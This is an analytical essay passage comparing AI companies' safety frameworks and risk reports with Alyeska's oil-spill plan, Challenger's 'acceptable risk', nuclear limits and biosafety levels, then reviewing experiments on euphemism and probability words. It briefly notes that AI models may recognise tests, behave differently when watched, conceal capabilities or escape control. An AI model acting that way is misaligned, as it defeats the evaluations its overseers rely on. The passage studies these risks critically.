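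Cohn's complaint about euphemism fits AI frameworks poorly. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, which is much plainer than "collateral damage". Her point about what the experts count fits better. Capability thresholds and marginal risk both concern one model at a time, so a company can fully follow its framework without stating the total risk to the public. Cohn also noticed that insiders argued about good and bad nuclear weapons but not about whether to have any. Critics of "responsible scaling" similarly objected that the policies cover how companies should scale and assume that they will scale.

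Cohn's claim that learning the language transforms the speaker is less convincing for AI. Siméon Campos and Oliver Habryka learned the vocabulary thoroughly and kept attacking its premises on a public forum, where the policies' defenders answered them. The strategists Cohn studied worked in a more closed community. Staff who apply a framework every day may resemble those strategists more than the critics do, but nobody has published a year of fieldwork among such staff.

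### Lee Clarke's fantasy documents

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil. The sociologist Lee Clarke went there that summer to interview officials and collect documents. In the public library in Valdez, where the Alaska pipeline ends, he discovered that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill, as he recalled in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*. He began to call such plans "fantasy documents" and built his book *Mission Improbable* (1999) around the idea. A fantasy document is a plan for a disaster that nobody knows how to handle. It can't guide people in an emergency, but it can convince them beforehand that experts are in charge.

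The oil companies had their own plan, written by Alyeska, the company that operates the pipeline for them. Clarke (1989) examined it in *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill*. The plan ran to 248 pages, perhaps two-thirds of them maps and equipment lists. State regulators had insisted on a scenario for a spill of 200,000 barrels, somewhat less than the 260,000 that the tanker lost. Alyeska gave this scenario about two pages and called such a spill highly unlikely. Its planners assumed a five-knot wind, flawless communications and perfect cooperation among all the agencies. They expected to recover half of the oil at sea and to leave only about 5 percent in the environment.

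When the spill happened, the barge that was supposed to carry floating barriers to the ship had been unloaded, and reloading it took ten hours. Alyeska's plan relied on dispersants, chemicals that break up oil, but only 4,000 gallons were on hand and an effective response would have required nearly 500,000. By the third day, winds of 70 miles an hour kept ships and aircraft away.

Clarke distinguishes fantasy documents from working plans mainly by how far they are based on experience. In his essay on the 2010 Gulf of Mexico spill, he set a low standard for success, recovering 20 percent of the oil, and wrote that nobody had ever met it on open water. Planners had applied methods that work for small spills in sheltered water to large spills with little change. They also assumed favourable conditions and never tested their equipment realistically. By contrast, nuclear plant operators and airline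 pilots practise handling failures in simulators.

Guillén (2001), reviewing the book, highlighted its argument that such documents turn uncertainty into "acceptable risk". Electric utilities, for instance, regularly restore power after storms, so they based their plans for nuclear accidents on their storm plans. This made an unfamiliar disaster look like a larger version of a familiar one.

Guillén complained that Clarke wavers on whether these documents cause harm or simply have no effect. The Alaskan evidence suggests some harm. Alyeska once had a team that only prepared for spills, but in the early 1980s, as the company grew confident in its system, it gave the team other primary duties. The years without a major accident may be as good an explanation for that change as the plan. Clarke also judged the plan after the disaster, and it is much harder to identify a fantasy document beforehand.

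With that caution, his criteria can be applied to AI frameworks.

| Sign of a fantasy document | Alyeska's plan | AI frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| No experience of the event | No successful response to a large spill on open water | No experience of an AI catastrophe, but many test results and some smaller incidents |
| Methods borrowed from easier cases | Methods for small spills in sheltered water | Refusals and monitoring developed for weaker models |
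| Favourable conditions | Light wind, perfect cooperation | Mixed: hired testers attack the safeguards, but some models can tell that they are in a test |
| No realistic rehearsal | Equipment never properly tested | Safeguards tested before release; OpenAI promised safety drills in 2023 and gave them lower priority in 2025 |

The parts of the frameworks that deal with misuse come closest to working plans. Companies pay people to break their safeguards, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published some of the results. The parts about models that might escape human control are supported by much less evidence, since existing tests cover small, staged versions of the problem. Anthropic's failure to screen some conversations for eleven months resembles the unloaded barge, because in both cases a documented safeguard was missing in practice.

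The frameworks also deal mostly with prevention, whereas Alyeska was planning its response to an accident. A company can't recall a stolen model once copies have spread, just as Alyeska couldn't undo a spill. A company may therefore be honest in writing a framework that covers only prevention, but that framework is not an emergency plan.

In one respect the AI companies have done better than Alyeska. According to the summary of Lee Clarke's book on his website, society would be safer if organisations admitted that they cannot control the uncontrollable. Anthropic came close to such an admission in 2026, when it wrote that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Clarke's criteria favour that passage, even though Anthropic used it to explain why it was giving up a promise.

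### The Space Shuttle and "acceptable risk"

On 28 January 1986, the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets because the rubber seals, called O-rings, had failed. Engineers had seen O-ring damage on earlier flights.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records of those flights. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she described how engineers repeatedly found damage that the design was not supposed to allow, studied it, concluded that the seals still had enough margin, and classified the joint as an "acceptable risk". This formal status let the shuttle fly with a known hazard that nobody had been able to remove. Engineers then treated the damage they had accepted as normal and judged the next case against it. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.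 Warnings could lose their force without anyone hiding them, because engineers could file each one under the official category.

Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, explains why the pressure went in one direction. NASA had persuaded Congress to approve the shuttle by promising that it would practically pay for itself by carrying customers' cargo, at a launch rate it never achieved. Meeting the schedule became essential, and a delay was out of the question unless data clearly showed that a part seriously threatened the flight.

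Under NASA's rules, a space shuttle could launch only if tests showed that it met every criterion, and engineers from different specialities were supposed to challenge each other. The final review had four levels and began a month or two before the flight. On paper, these rules were more demanding than anything in the AI frameworks, where one executive may be able to overrule the advisers.

Vaughan compares NASA with American air traffic control, which has also been short of money and staff but has mostly stayed safe. One difference is that controllers direct standardised aircraft, while the shuttle was experimental and its engineers learned crucial things only by flying it. AI models are more like the shuttle, because each new one differs from the last and its developers discover some of its abilities and faults only after release.

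Google DeepMind is free to move an alert threshold after a model has crossed it, which creates a particular risk of the drift that Vaughan described. Moving a badly placed threshold is sensible, but a company that did so after every new model would be repeating NASA's sequence. At NASA, in practice, the person who wanted a delay had to prove the danger. Other frameworks partly guard against this drift by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed. In 2024 Anthropic required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold, and OpenAI decided to act while it could not rule out that Astra was Critical.

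In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and management gave the very low ones. If management had been right, he observed, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. He concluded that officials had altered the safety criteria, subtly and often with apparently logical arguments, so that they could still certify flights on time.

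Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. A risk of 1 in 100 per flight would have meant about a 22 percent chance of at least one loss by then, compared with about 0.025 percent for a risk of 1 in 100,000. By the time NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, two shuttles had been lost in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

NASA's experience complicates the demand that AI companies attach probabilities to their thresholds. Campos was right that nobody can check a word such as "unlikely", but NASA's managers had a number, and it reassured people at least as well as a vague word would have. The number was useful to outsiders only because Feynman could compare it with what the engineers believed and with the flight record. An AI company that announced a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe would need to publish its reasoning, and preferably the estimates of staff who disagree.

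### How reactor engineers set limits

Nuclear power is the best case for threshold language, because its limits came with methods of calculation and a regulator who could refuse a licence. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) traces the approach to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb and then on commercial reactors. Starr derived an upper limit for nuclear power from the risks people already accept in everyday life, a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 10,000 per person. He proposed that designers aim far lower, at about a hundredth of the smallest risk that natural hazards pose to everyone.

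The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used the same kind of comparison in the safety goals it adopted in 1986. One goal is that, for people living near a plant, the risk of dying in a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk of dying in other accidents.

Nobody can operate a reactor for 10,000 years to see how often its core melts, so engineers calculate the chance from its parts. Suppose that a reactor has two cooling pumps, that each fails 1 time in 100 when needed, and that the core overheats only if both fail. If the failures are independent, the chance that both pumps fail is

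1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

Engineers can test pumps thousands of times, so they can base their failure calculations on measurements. Those calculations go wrong when one event disables two pumps at once. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami flooded most of the plant's backup generators at once. AI companies that stack several safeguards face the same problem, because a single trick may defeat both a model's refusals and the filter behind it.

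Khlaaf and West also describe Safety Integrity Levels, a scale engineers use for industrial protective systems. A system at level 1 fails between 1 and 10 percent of the time when needed, and each higher level is ten times as strict, so a system at level 4 fails at most 0.01 percent of the time. By that measure, Astra's refusals would reach only level 1, because 8.5 percent of the trick requests in OpenAI's test got through. The comparison is rough, because the test left out the released model's other filters and industrial systems don't usually face opponents who keep looking for a weakness. But it shows what a stated level of assurance for a safeguard looks like, and the frameworks don't include one.

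Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies are weakening this tradition. In Starr's scheme, technical experts estimate a risk, and society decides through its institutions how much of it to accept. They say AI companies do both, and justify looser limits by appealing to a race with China and to speculative dangers. The companies have also changed the meaning of safety engineering terms, which Khlaaf and West call "safety revisionism". For example, a safety case traditionally shows that a particular system in a particular setting meets a limit that has already been set. Khlaaf and West fault Google DeepMind for using safety cases to set the limits. Officials who know the older meaning may then approve a system that has only "a veneer of safety".

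This goes further than the charge of safety-washing because it specifies whom the words could mislead, namely officials who approve military and other critical systems. Khlaaf and West point to a US Defense Department task force that evaluated AI models by their general capabilities rather than by the standards for particular military uses. They contrast this with aviation, where regulators certify a type of aircraft against requirements for that type, rather than certifying vehicles in general.

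A defender of the frameworks can answer that a general-purpose model has no single use to certify, so its developer has to start from what the model can do. The frameworks also don't exempt anyone from existing law, so a company that put an AI model in charge of a reactor's cooling would still have to satisfy the nuclear regulator. Khlaaf and West's warning therefore depends on officials accepting the newer vocabulary in place of the older standards, and the evidence they offer for this comes mainly from defence.

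The early nuclear tradition was also less orderly than their account suggests. Starr worked for a company that wanted to sell reactors, so there too a technologist with a commercial interest helped propose the limits. Clarke noted in his 1989 paper that professionals in the early years of civilian nuclear power were extremely confident of its safety despite little objective evidence, and that their confidence discouraged candid public debate. Measurement and outside scrutiny improved over decades. This history makes the immaturity of AI frameworks less surprising, but AI could become dangerous before its frameworks have had decades to improve.

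Starr's upper limit would also need changes to suit AI. In a country of 330 million, a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that kills a million people has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths a year. The average person's yearly risk is about 1 in 33,000, which is within the limit of 1 in 10,000, but few people would accept that chance of a million deaths. Engineers therefore also consider societal risk, the probability of a single event with many deaths. Khlaaf and West worry that autocratic governments put too much weight on societal risk, while democracies use a mixture. But the AI frameworks mostly address disasters of this kind, which a limit on individual risk alone would miss.

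### Biosafety levels, the model for Anthropic's levels

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels of microbiology laboratories. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and National Institutes of Health describe four biosafety levels in a joint manual.

| Level | Typical germs | What the laboratory needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not known to make healthy adults ill, such as harmless strains of *E. coli* | Basic good practice and a sink for washing hands |
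| 2 | A moderate hazard, such as *Salmonella* | Restricted access, protective clothing, and enclosed cabinets for work that might release droplets |
| 3 | Can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, such as tuberculosis | All open work in cabinets, two sets of self-closing doors, and air that flows inward |
| 4 | Often fatal and hard to treat, such as Marburg virus | An isolated zone, sealed suits with their own air or sealed cabinets, and a shower on the way out |

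The analogy holds for the basic rule that stronger containment must be ready before more dangerous work begins. In both fields, the safeguards needed also depend on context. A laboratory may test blood samples containing a virus at one containment level but need a higher one to grow large quantities of it, just as an AI company may need more safeguards for a public release than for a small trial.

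Microbiologists, however, use separate scales for germs ("risk groups") and laboratories ("biosafety levels"). Anthropic used the same numbers for models and safeguards until 2024.

A bigger difference is that microbiologists usually know what they are handling. They can identify a germ and look up whom it has infected, how it spreads and how many of its victims died. An AI company finds out what a new model can do by testing it after creating it, and the model may behave differently under test. The biosafety manual also specified all four levels from the beginning, whereas Anthropic never finished defining its higher levels. A laboratory that wanted to work with Marburg virus could therefore read in the manual what it had to build.

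The aim of containment also differs. A level 4 laboratory confines its viruses and admits very few people, whereas an AI company sells the use of its models to millions. ASL-3 security, which protects a model's weights from theft, is quite like a laboratory's walls. The safeguards on the released model have no real counterpart in the biosafety manual, because no laboratory gives customers access to its pathogens and trusts them to use that access properly.

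Outsiders can also check a laboratory more easily. An inspector can measure whether air flows inward and see whether there are two sets of doors. The manual is only guidance, but funding conditions and federal rules on the most dangerous germs make much of it binding. Even so, in 2014, CDC staff who believed they had killed a batch of anthrax bacteria sent it from a high-containment laboratory to others at a lower level, where colleagues handled it without enough protection. The levels were clear, but the staff were wrong about what was in the tubes. AI companies run the same risk whenever they rely on a test to place a model below a threshold.

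### What separated useful thresholds from soothing ones

None of the obvious remedies was enough on its own. NASA's managers had a number and a strict procedure, and regulators in Alaska demanded a scenario for a large spill, then approved the one they received. These cases support only tentative conclusions, since there are few of them and researchers studied several because something had gone wrong.

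The thresholds that worked best were based on evidence from conditions similar to those in which they would be applied. Reactor engineers had tested their pumps and operators had practised for emergencies, whereas Alyeska had only dealt with small spills. AI companies can get such evidence for some kinds of misuse by giving skilled attackers enough time to attempt it, but they can't yet get much for a model that conceals its capabilities.

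The burden of proof also mattered. A threshold restrains people when those who want to proceed must show that it is safe, and NASA's experience shows how quickly that restraint disappears when those who want to delay must prove the danger instead. The burden can shift while the wording stays the same, so a company's conduct when its tests are ambiguous reveals more about whether its threshold will restrain it than its definition of "acceptable" does.

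A threshold also has to stay in place while the evidence comes in. Engineers must sometimes correct a limit, but if the people who want to proceed can also redefine what damage counts as normal, they will tend to loosen the limit as damage occurs. Someone outside the organisation therefore needs enough information to object and enough authority to refuse. Alaska's regulators had the authority but relied on the industry for their information. When METR examined Anthropic's research in 2026, it saw a great deal of internal data but could not have stopped anything.

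## What experiments and surveys show about the effect of such wording

Carol Cohn could not tell how much the strategists' language had changed her mind and how much spending time with them had. An experiment that varies only the wording can isolate its effect, but no published experiment appears to have done this with the text of an AI framework. The closest evidence comes from studies of milder and harsher words for disputed acts, and of the probability words in climate reports.

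### Milder words for the same act

Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling the narrative*, ran a series of experiments with 1,906 US residents. Participants judged actions from short descriptions. Each description used either an agreeable term, such as "enhanced interrogation", or a disagreeable one with a related meaning, such as "torture". Participants judged an action more favourably when its description used the agreeable term.

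Walker and colleagues report that the effect shrank but did not disappear when they added a detailed description of what each action involved. That is partly good news for AI frameworks, since many define their terms. "Severe harm" is less likely to mislead someone who has read OpenAI's definition than someone who sees the phrase in a headline.

Participants also considered both kinds of description largely truthful, and they trusted people who used them more than they trusted liars. In the University of Waterloo's *The truth about doublespeak*, Alexander Walker concludes that speakers may be able to use such language "often without correction". If readers who are swayed by a term don't feel deceived, few of them will complain of safety-washing, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that the term is harmless.

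These results may not apply directly to AI. The paired terms differ in content as well as tone. "Torture" implies cruelty, while "enhanced interrogation" leaves that open, so some of the change in judgement may be a sensible response to different information. Participants also judged whether an action was good, not how likely it was to cause a disaster. A reader of a framework might find a release more acceptable because the company calls the remaining risk "residual", without thinking the model any less dangerous.

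The frameworks mix mild and alarming words. "Uplift" is a pleasant word for help with making a weapon, and "residual risk" is a mild term for the chance that people die despite the safeguards, while "critical", "severe" and "catastrophic" are alarming. On the evidence from Walker and colleagues, the mild words should make readers more favourable and the alarming words less so, but nobody can predict the net effect of a whole document by adding up the effects of its individual words.

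### How readers translate "very unlikely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, assigns a range to each of its probability words. "Likely" means at least 66 percent, "very likely" at least 90 percent, "unlikely" at most 33 percent, and "very unlikely" at most 10 percent. AI companies rarely publish such a scale, so their readers usually can't look up the range a word stands for, as the panel's readers can.

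Readers often misunderstand probability terms even when the terms have official definitions. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave American readers sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probabilities the writers had in mind. The answers differed from the official ranges even among readers who could consult the table of definitions.

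Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, then repeated the test with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the panel intended, and the pattern was similar everywhere. When the researchers printed the numerical range beside each word, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)", readers' interpretations moved closer to the official meanings, they distinguished the terms better, and speakers of different languages agreed more.

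The drift towards 50 percent suggests that vague probability words can make readers more worried than the writer intended, contrary to critics who think such words lull the public. If a company writes "very unlikely" and means 1 percent, many readers will probably assume a higher probability. If it writes that harm is "likely to be mitigated", they will probably assume mitigation is less likely than the company meant.

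Siméon Campos complained that "unlikely" could hide an alarming figure. He could still be right about how readers feel, because Budescu and colleagues measured only the numbers that readers assign to such words. A reader might well tell a researcher that "very unlikely" means 10 percent, yet feel much calmer than someone who had read "a one in ten chance".

Budescu (2016) advised the panel to keep the words and add numbers, because some readers prefer words and others prefer numbers. Writers could also narrow a word's standard range when the evidence allowed it. If "likely" normally meant 60 to 85 percent, for example, they could write "Likely (65%–75%)". AI companies usually defend their vague wording by saying that precise figures would be false precision. Adding numbers to words would suit them, because they could make the range as wide as they like.

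Numerical probabilities can also be hard to interpret. In *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, Dethier (2023) points out that the IPCC calculates its likelihoods with two kinds of statistics that rest on different ideas of what a probability is. He concludes that the IPCC's likelihood words express only how compatible the evidence is with a claim, according to some method of scoring. An AI company's figure for the chance of hidden misalignment would be even further from a measured frequency, since it would mostly summarise what its staff believe. Adding numbers shows readers what the writer meant, but the writer can still be wrong, as NASA's managers were.

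### The wording of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic assessed the danger of misaligned models through eight main claims, stated in words without percentages. The third claim is that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". This is misalignment that could contribute to a catastrophe, shows up across a broad range of situations, and has escaped Anthropic's notice. The sixth claim is that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

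Readers need both claims because Anthropic treats each risk as a product of three factors, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report*:

risk = chance that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

The words can be interpreted in many ways. The table compares the IPCC's scale with one from a survey of American adults, which GovAI published in Appendix B of its 2019 report on attitudes to AI.

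| Phrase | Where Anthropic uses it | IPCC | GovAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Unknown severe pervasive misalignment | Up to 10% | Below 5% |
| Unlikely | Two of the four supporting arguments | Up to 33% | 5–20% |
| Somewhat unlikely | The other two supporting arguments | Not on the scale | 20–40% |
| Somewhat likely | Mitigation of the resulting harm | Not on the scale | 60–80% |

As an illustration, suppose that one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 percent and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" to mean that 70 percent of the harm would be prevented. Another reader takes them to mean 10 percent and 50 percent. Leaving aside how large the harm would be, the remaining risk is

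1% × 30% = 0.3%

for the first reader and

10% × 50% = 5%

for the second. These are not Anthropic's estimates. Both are reasonable readings of what it wrote, though, and they differ by a factor of about 17. If everyone used GovAI's scale, the remaining risk would be at most 2 percent (5% × 40%), so even a rough published scale would rule out the most alarming of these readings.

None of the eight claims includes a rating of the middle factor, the expected harm if such misalignment exists. If two readers also disagreed tenfold about that harm, then even if both accepted all eight claims, their estimates of the risk could differ by a factor of more than 160.

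It is also hard to tell how Anthropic arrived at "very unlikely". It gives four supporting arguments, none of which is that strong by its own account: two make the misalignment "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they rest on different evidence. Suppose someone starts at even odds, and that each argument alone would bring them to the middle of GovAI's range, which is 12.5 percent for "unlikely" and 30 percent for "somewhat unlikely". Those are odds of 1 to 7 and 3 to 7. If the arguments are fully independent, the odds multiply:

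1/7 × 1/7 × 3/7 × 3/7 = 9/2401

That is a chance of about 0.4 percent. If the four arguments all rest on the same evidence, the reader's estimate should stop at 12.5 percent, which is only "unlikely" on GovAI's scale.

Anthropic's arguments overlap to some extent. As Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its claims would fail together if its models were better at acting covertly than it believes. To fix this, Anthropic would have to explain how much each argument adds to the others, and a better vocabulary would not do that.

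The overall rating has a similar problem, because the same label can cover different levels of risk. In February, Anthropic called the risk from sabotage by its latest model "very low but not negligible". In April, it again called the risk "very low" but said it was higher than for previous models. In August, it changed the rating to "low", and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported the change as a rise in risk.

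Anthropic may not have meant quite that. According to Mowshowitz, it argued that its claims supported "very low" but chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain. The IPCC uses one set of terms for likelihood and another for confidence, but Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" does not distinguish a rise in risk from a loss of confidence.

### From short texts to regulators and staff

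The people in these experiments read a sentence or two on subjects outside their work. A regulator or a safety engineer may spend days on a framework, know the subject, and be able to ask the company what it meant. These differences should weaken some of the effects, but not all.

A long document should reduce the effect of euphemism, because detail did so in the experiments by Walker and colleagues. But it may increase disagreement about probability words. People agree more about what such a word means when they see it alone than when they see it in a statement about a real forecast, where their own expectations also affect how they read it. Two experts who read a 186-page risk report could therefore disagree more about what "unlikely" means than two people who saw only the word. Many officials will read only the executive summary, so their situation will be closer to that of the participants.

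In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues built lists of probability terms from evidence about how people use the words. Readers in both fields understood these lists better than the official ones. Intelligence agencies had thought hard about their terms, so experience with a vocabulary does not guarantee that its users agree on what it means.

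The reaction to the August report gives some idea of how informed readers respond to vague wording. Mowshowitz rejected the sixth claim, arguing that if nobody has noticed that a model is pervasively misaligned, nobody is likely to have prevented the harm. He then softened his objection because Anthropic "only say 'somewhat likely' which is not that likely." The vague phrase had made the claim hard to disagree with. Likewise, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR staff could question the method and still agree that the risk was low, since "low" is not a precise commitment.

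However, the wording did not make these readers complacent. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, review the report, and published the review. Claude described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and the decision to raise the risk rating as "genuinely contested inside the company", The Next Web reported. Senior staff evidently thought the difference between "very low" and "low" was worth arguing about. These few people had unusual reasons to read carefully, so their reactions are weak evidence of how a typical official would read the wording.

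Experiments of this kind are weakest as evidence about long-term effects, because they measure responses to a single reading, whereas a company's staff may use the same terms every day for years. Repetition might weaken the effect of an alarming or soothing word. Cohn's claim that a vocabulary changes the people who speak it is about this kind of repeated exposure. Walker's and Budescu's work neither supports nor refutes that claim.

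### What polls ask about AI risk

When a company calls a risk "acceptable", it raises the question of who accepts it. There appears to be no published survey on what chance of an AI catastrophe the public would accept in return for AI's benefits. Pollsters have mostly asked how likely people think a catastrophe is, or how much they worry about it.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023 about a pause on some AI research, regulation like that of the Food and Drug Administration, worry about AI's negative effects, the chance of extinction within 10 and 50 years, and whether AI would do more good or harm. None of these questions was about how much risk people would accept. The campaign group PauseAI lists a British poll in which people put the probability of human extinction from AI at 9 percent, but people who give that estimate may consider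 a risk that high unacceptable.

Support for a pause or for regulation is more relevant, because it suggests that people find the present risk too high. But it doesn't show how much risk they would accept, and someone might want regulation of a risk they consider small.

Experts' answers also depend on the question. PauseAI reports that in a 2023 survey, AI researchers' average estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction ranged from 14 to 19.4 percent, depending on the phrasing. The versions differed in scope as well as wording, so the survey doesn't isolate the effect of wording, but the results are a reason not to treat any one figure as what researchers believe.

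The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich refused to take part in the survey. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who expect doom. He thinks that even asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI poses an extinction threat. The complaint about the frameworks is the opposite, that their administrative language makes the danger seem duller. The two complaints are compatible, since wording can make a danger more or less vivid without showing the reader how large it is.

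Few people have a considered view on whether a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year is tolerable, so if a survey asks them to pick an acceptable level from a list, they may choose a figure from the middle. A pollster could instead ask whether they would accept a stated extra chance of a disaster in return for a medical breakthrough five years sooner, and vary the chance between groups to find the level at which about half refuse. The answers would also show whether people who accept a risk to themselves would accept it on behalf of everyone else.

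### An experiment on the frameworks' own words

Researchers could test the frameworks' wording directly, at modest cost. They would describe what an invented AI model can do, how often its safeguards fail, how many people are likely to try to misuse it, and how many people a successful attack would kill. Every participant would get the same facts in one of three versions.

- Administrative: the company assessed the residual risk, found it acceptable and approved deployment.
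- Plain: the company knew that the model might still help someone kill thousands of people, and decided to release it.
- Administrative with numbers: the first version, with a probability range beside each judgement.

Afterwards, participants would estimate the yearly chance of a disaster and the number of deaths. They would also say how worried they were, whether they would allow the release, whether they trusted the company, and who had decided that the risk was acceptable. Measuring both estimates and worry would show whether wording can calm people without changing their estimates.

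There is no reliable risk estimate for real models, so the experiment would use an invented one. The facts given about it would determine the expected harm, and researchers could check whether the administrative version led people to underestimate that harm or the plain version led them to overestimate it.

Half of the participants should read a short notice, and the other half should read a document of realistic length with definitions, since earlier research suggests that length could matter in either direction. Three versions at two lengths make six groups. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a small difference (a fifth of a standard deviation) between any two groups, the researchers would need about 400 people in each, or 2,400 in all, which is close to the size of the Rethink Priorities poll.

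Neither Walker nor Budescu studied names and levels, but the same participants could take a short test on them. Some would read that a model had "reached AI Safety Level 3" and others that it had "abilities dangerous enough to require AI Safety Level 3 safeguards". Both groups would then say whether the model was safer or more dangerous than one at level 2. Similar tests could try a coloured scale or compare "Responsible Scaling Policy" with "Scaling Policy", the name change critics asked for in 2023.

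Regulators and company staff are harder to study because they are few and busy. An experiment with two groups of 50 could reliably detect only effects larger than half a standard deviation. If it found none, the wording might still have a smaller effect on the people who decide whether to release a model.
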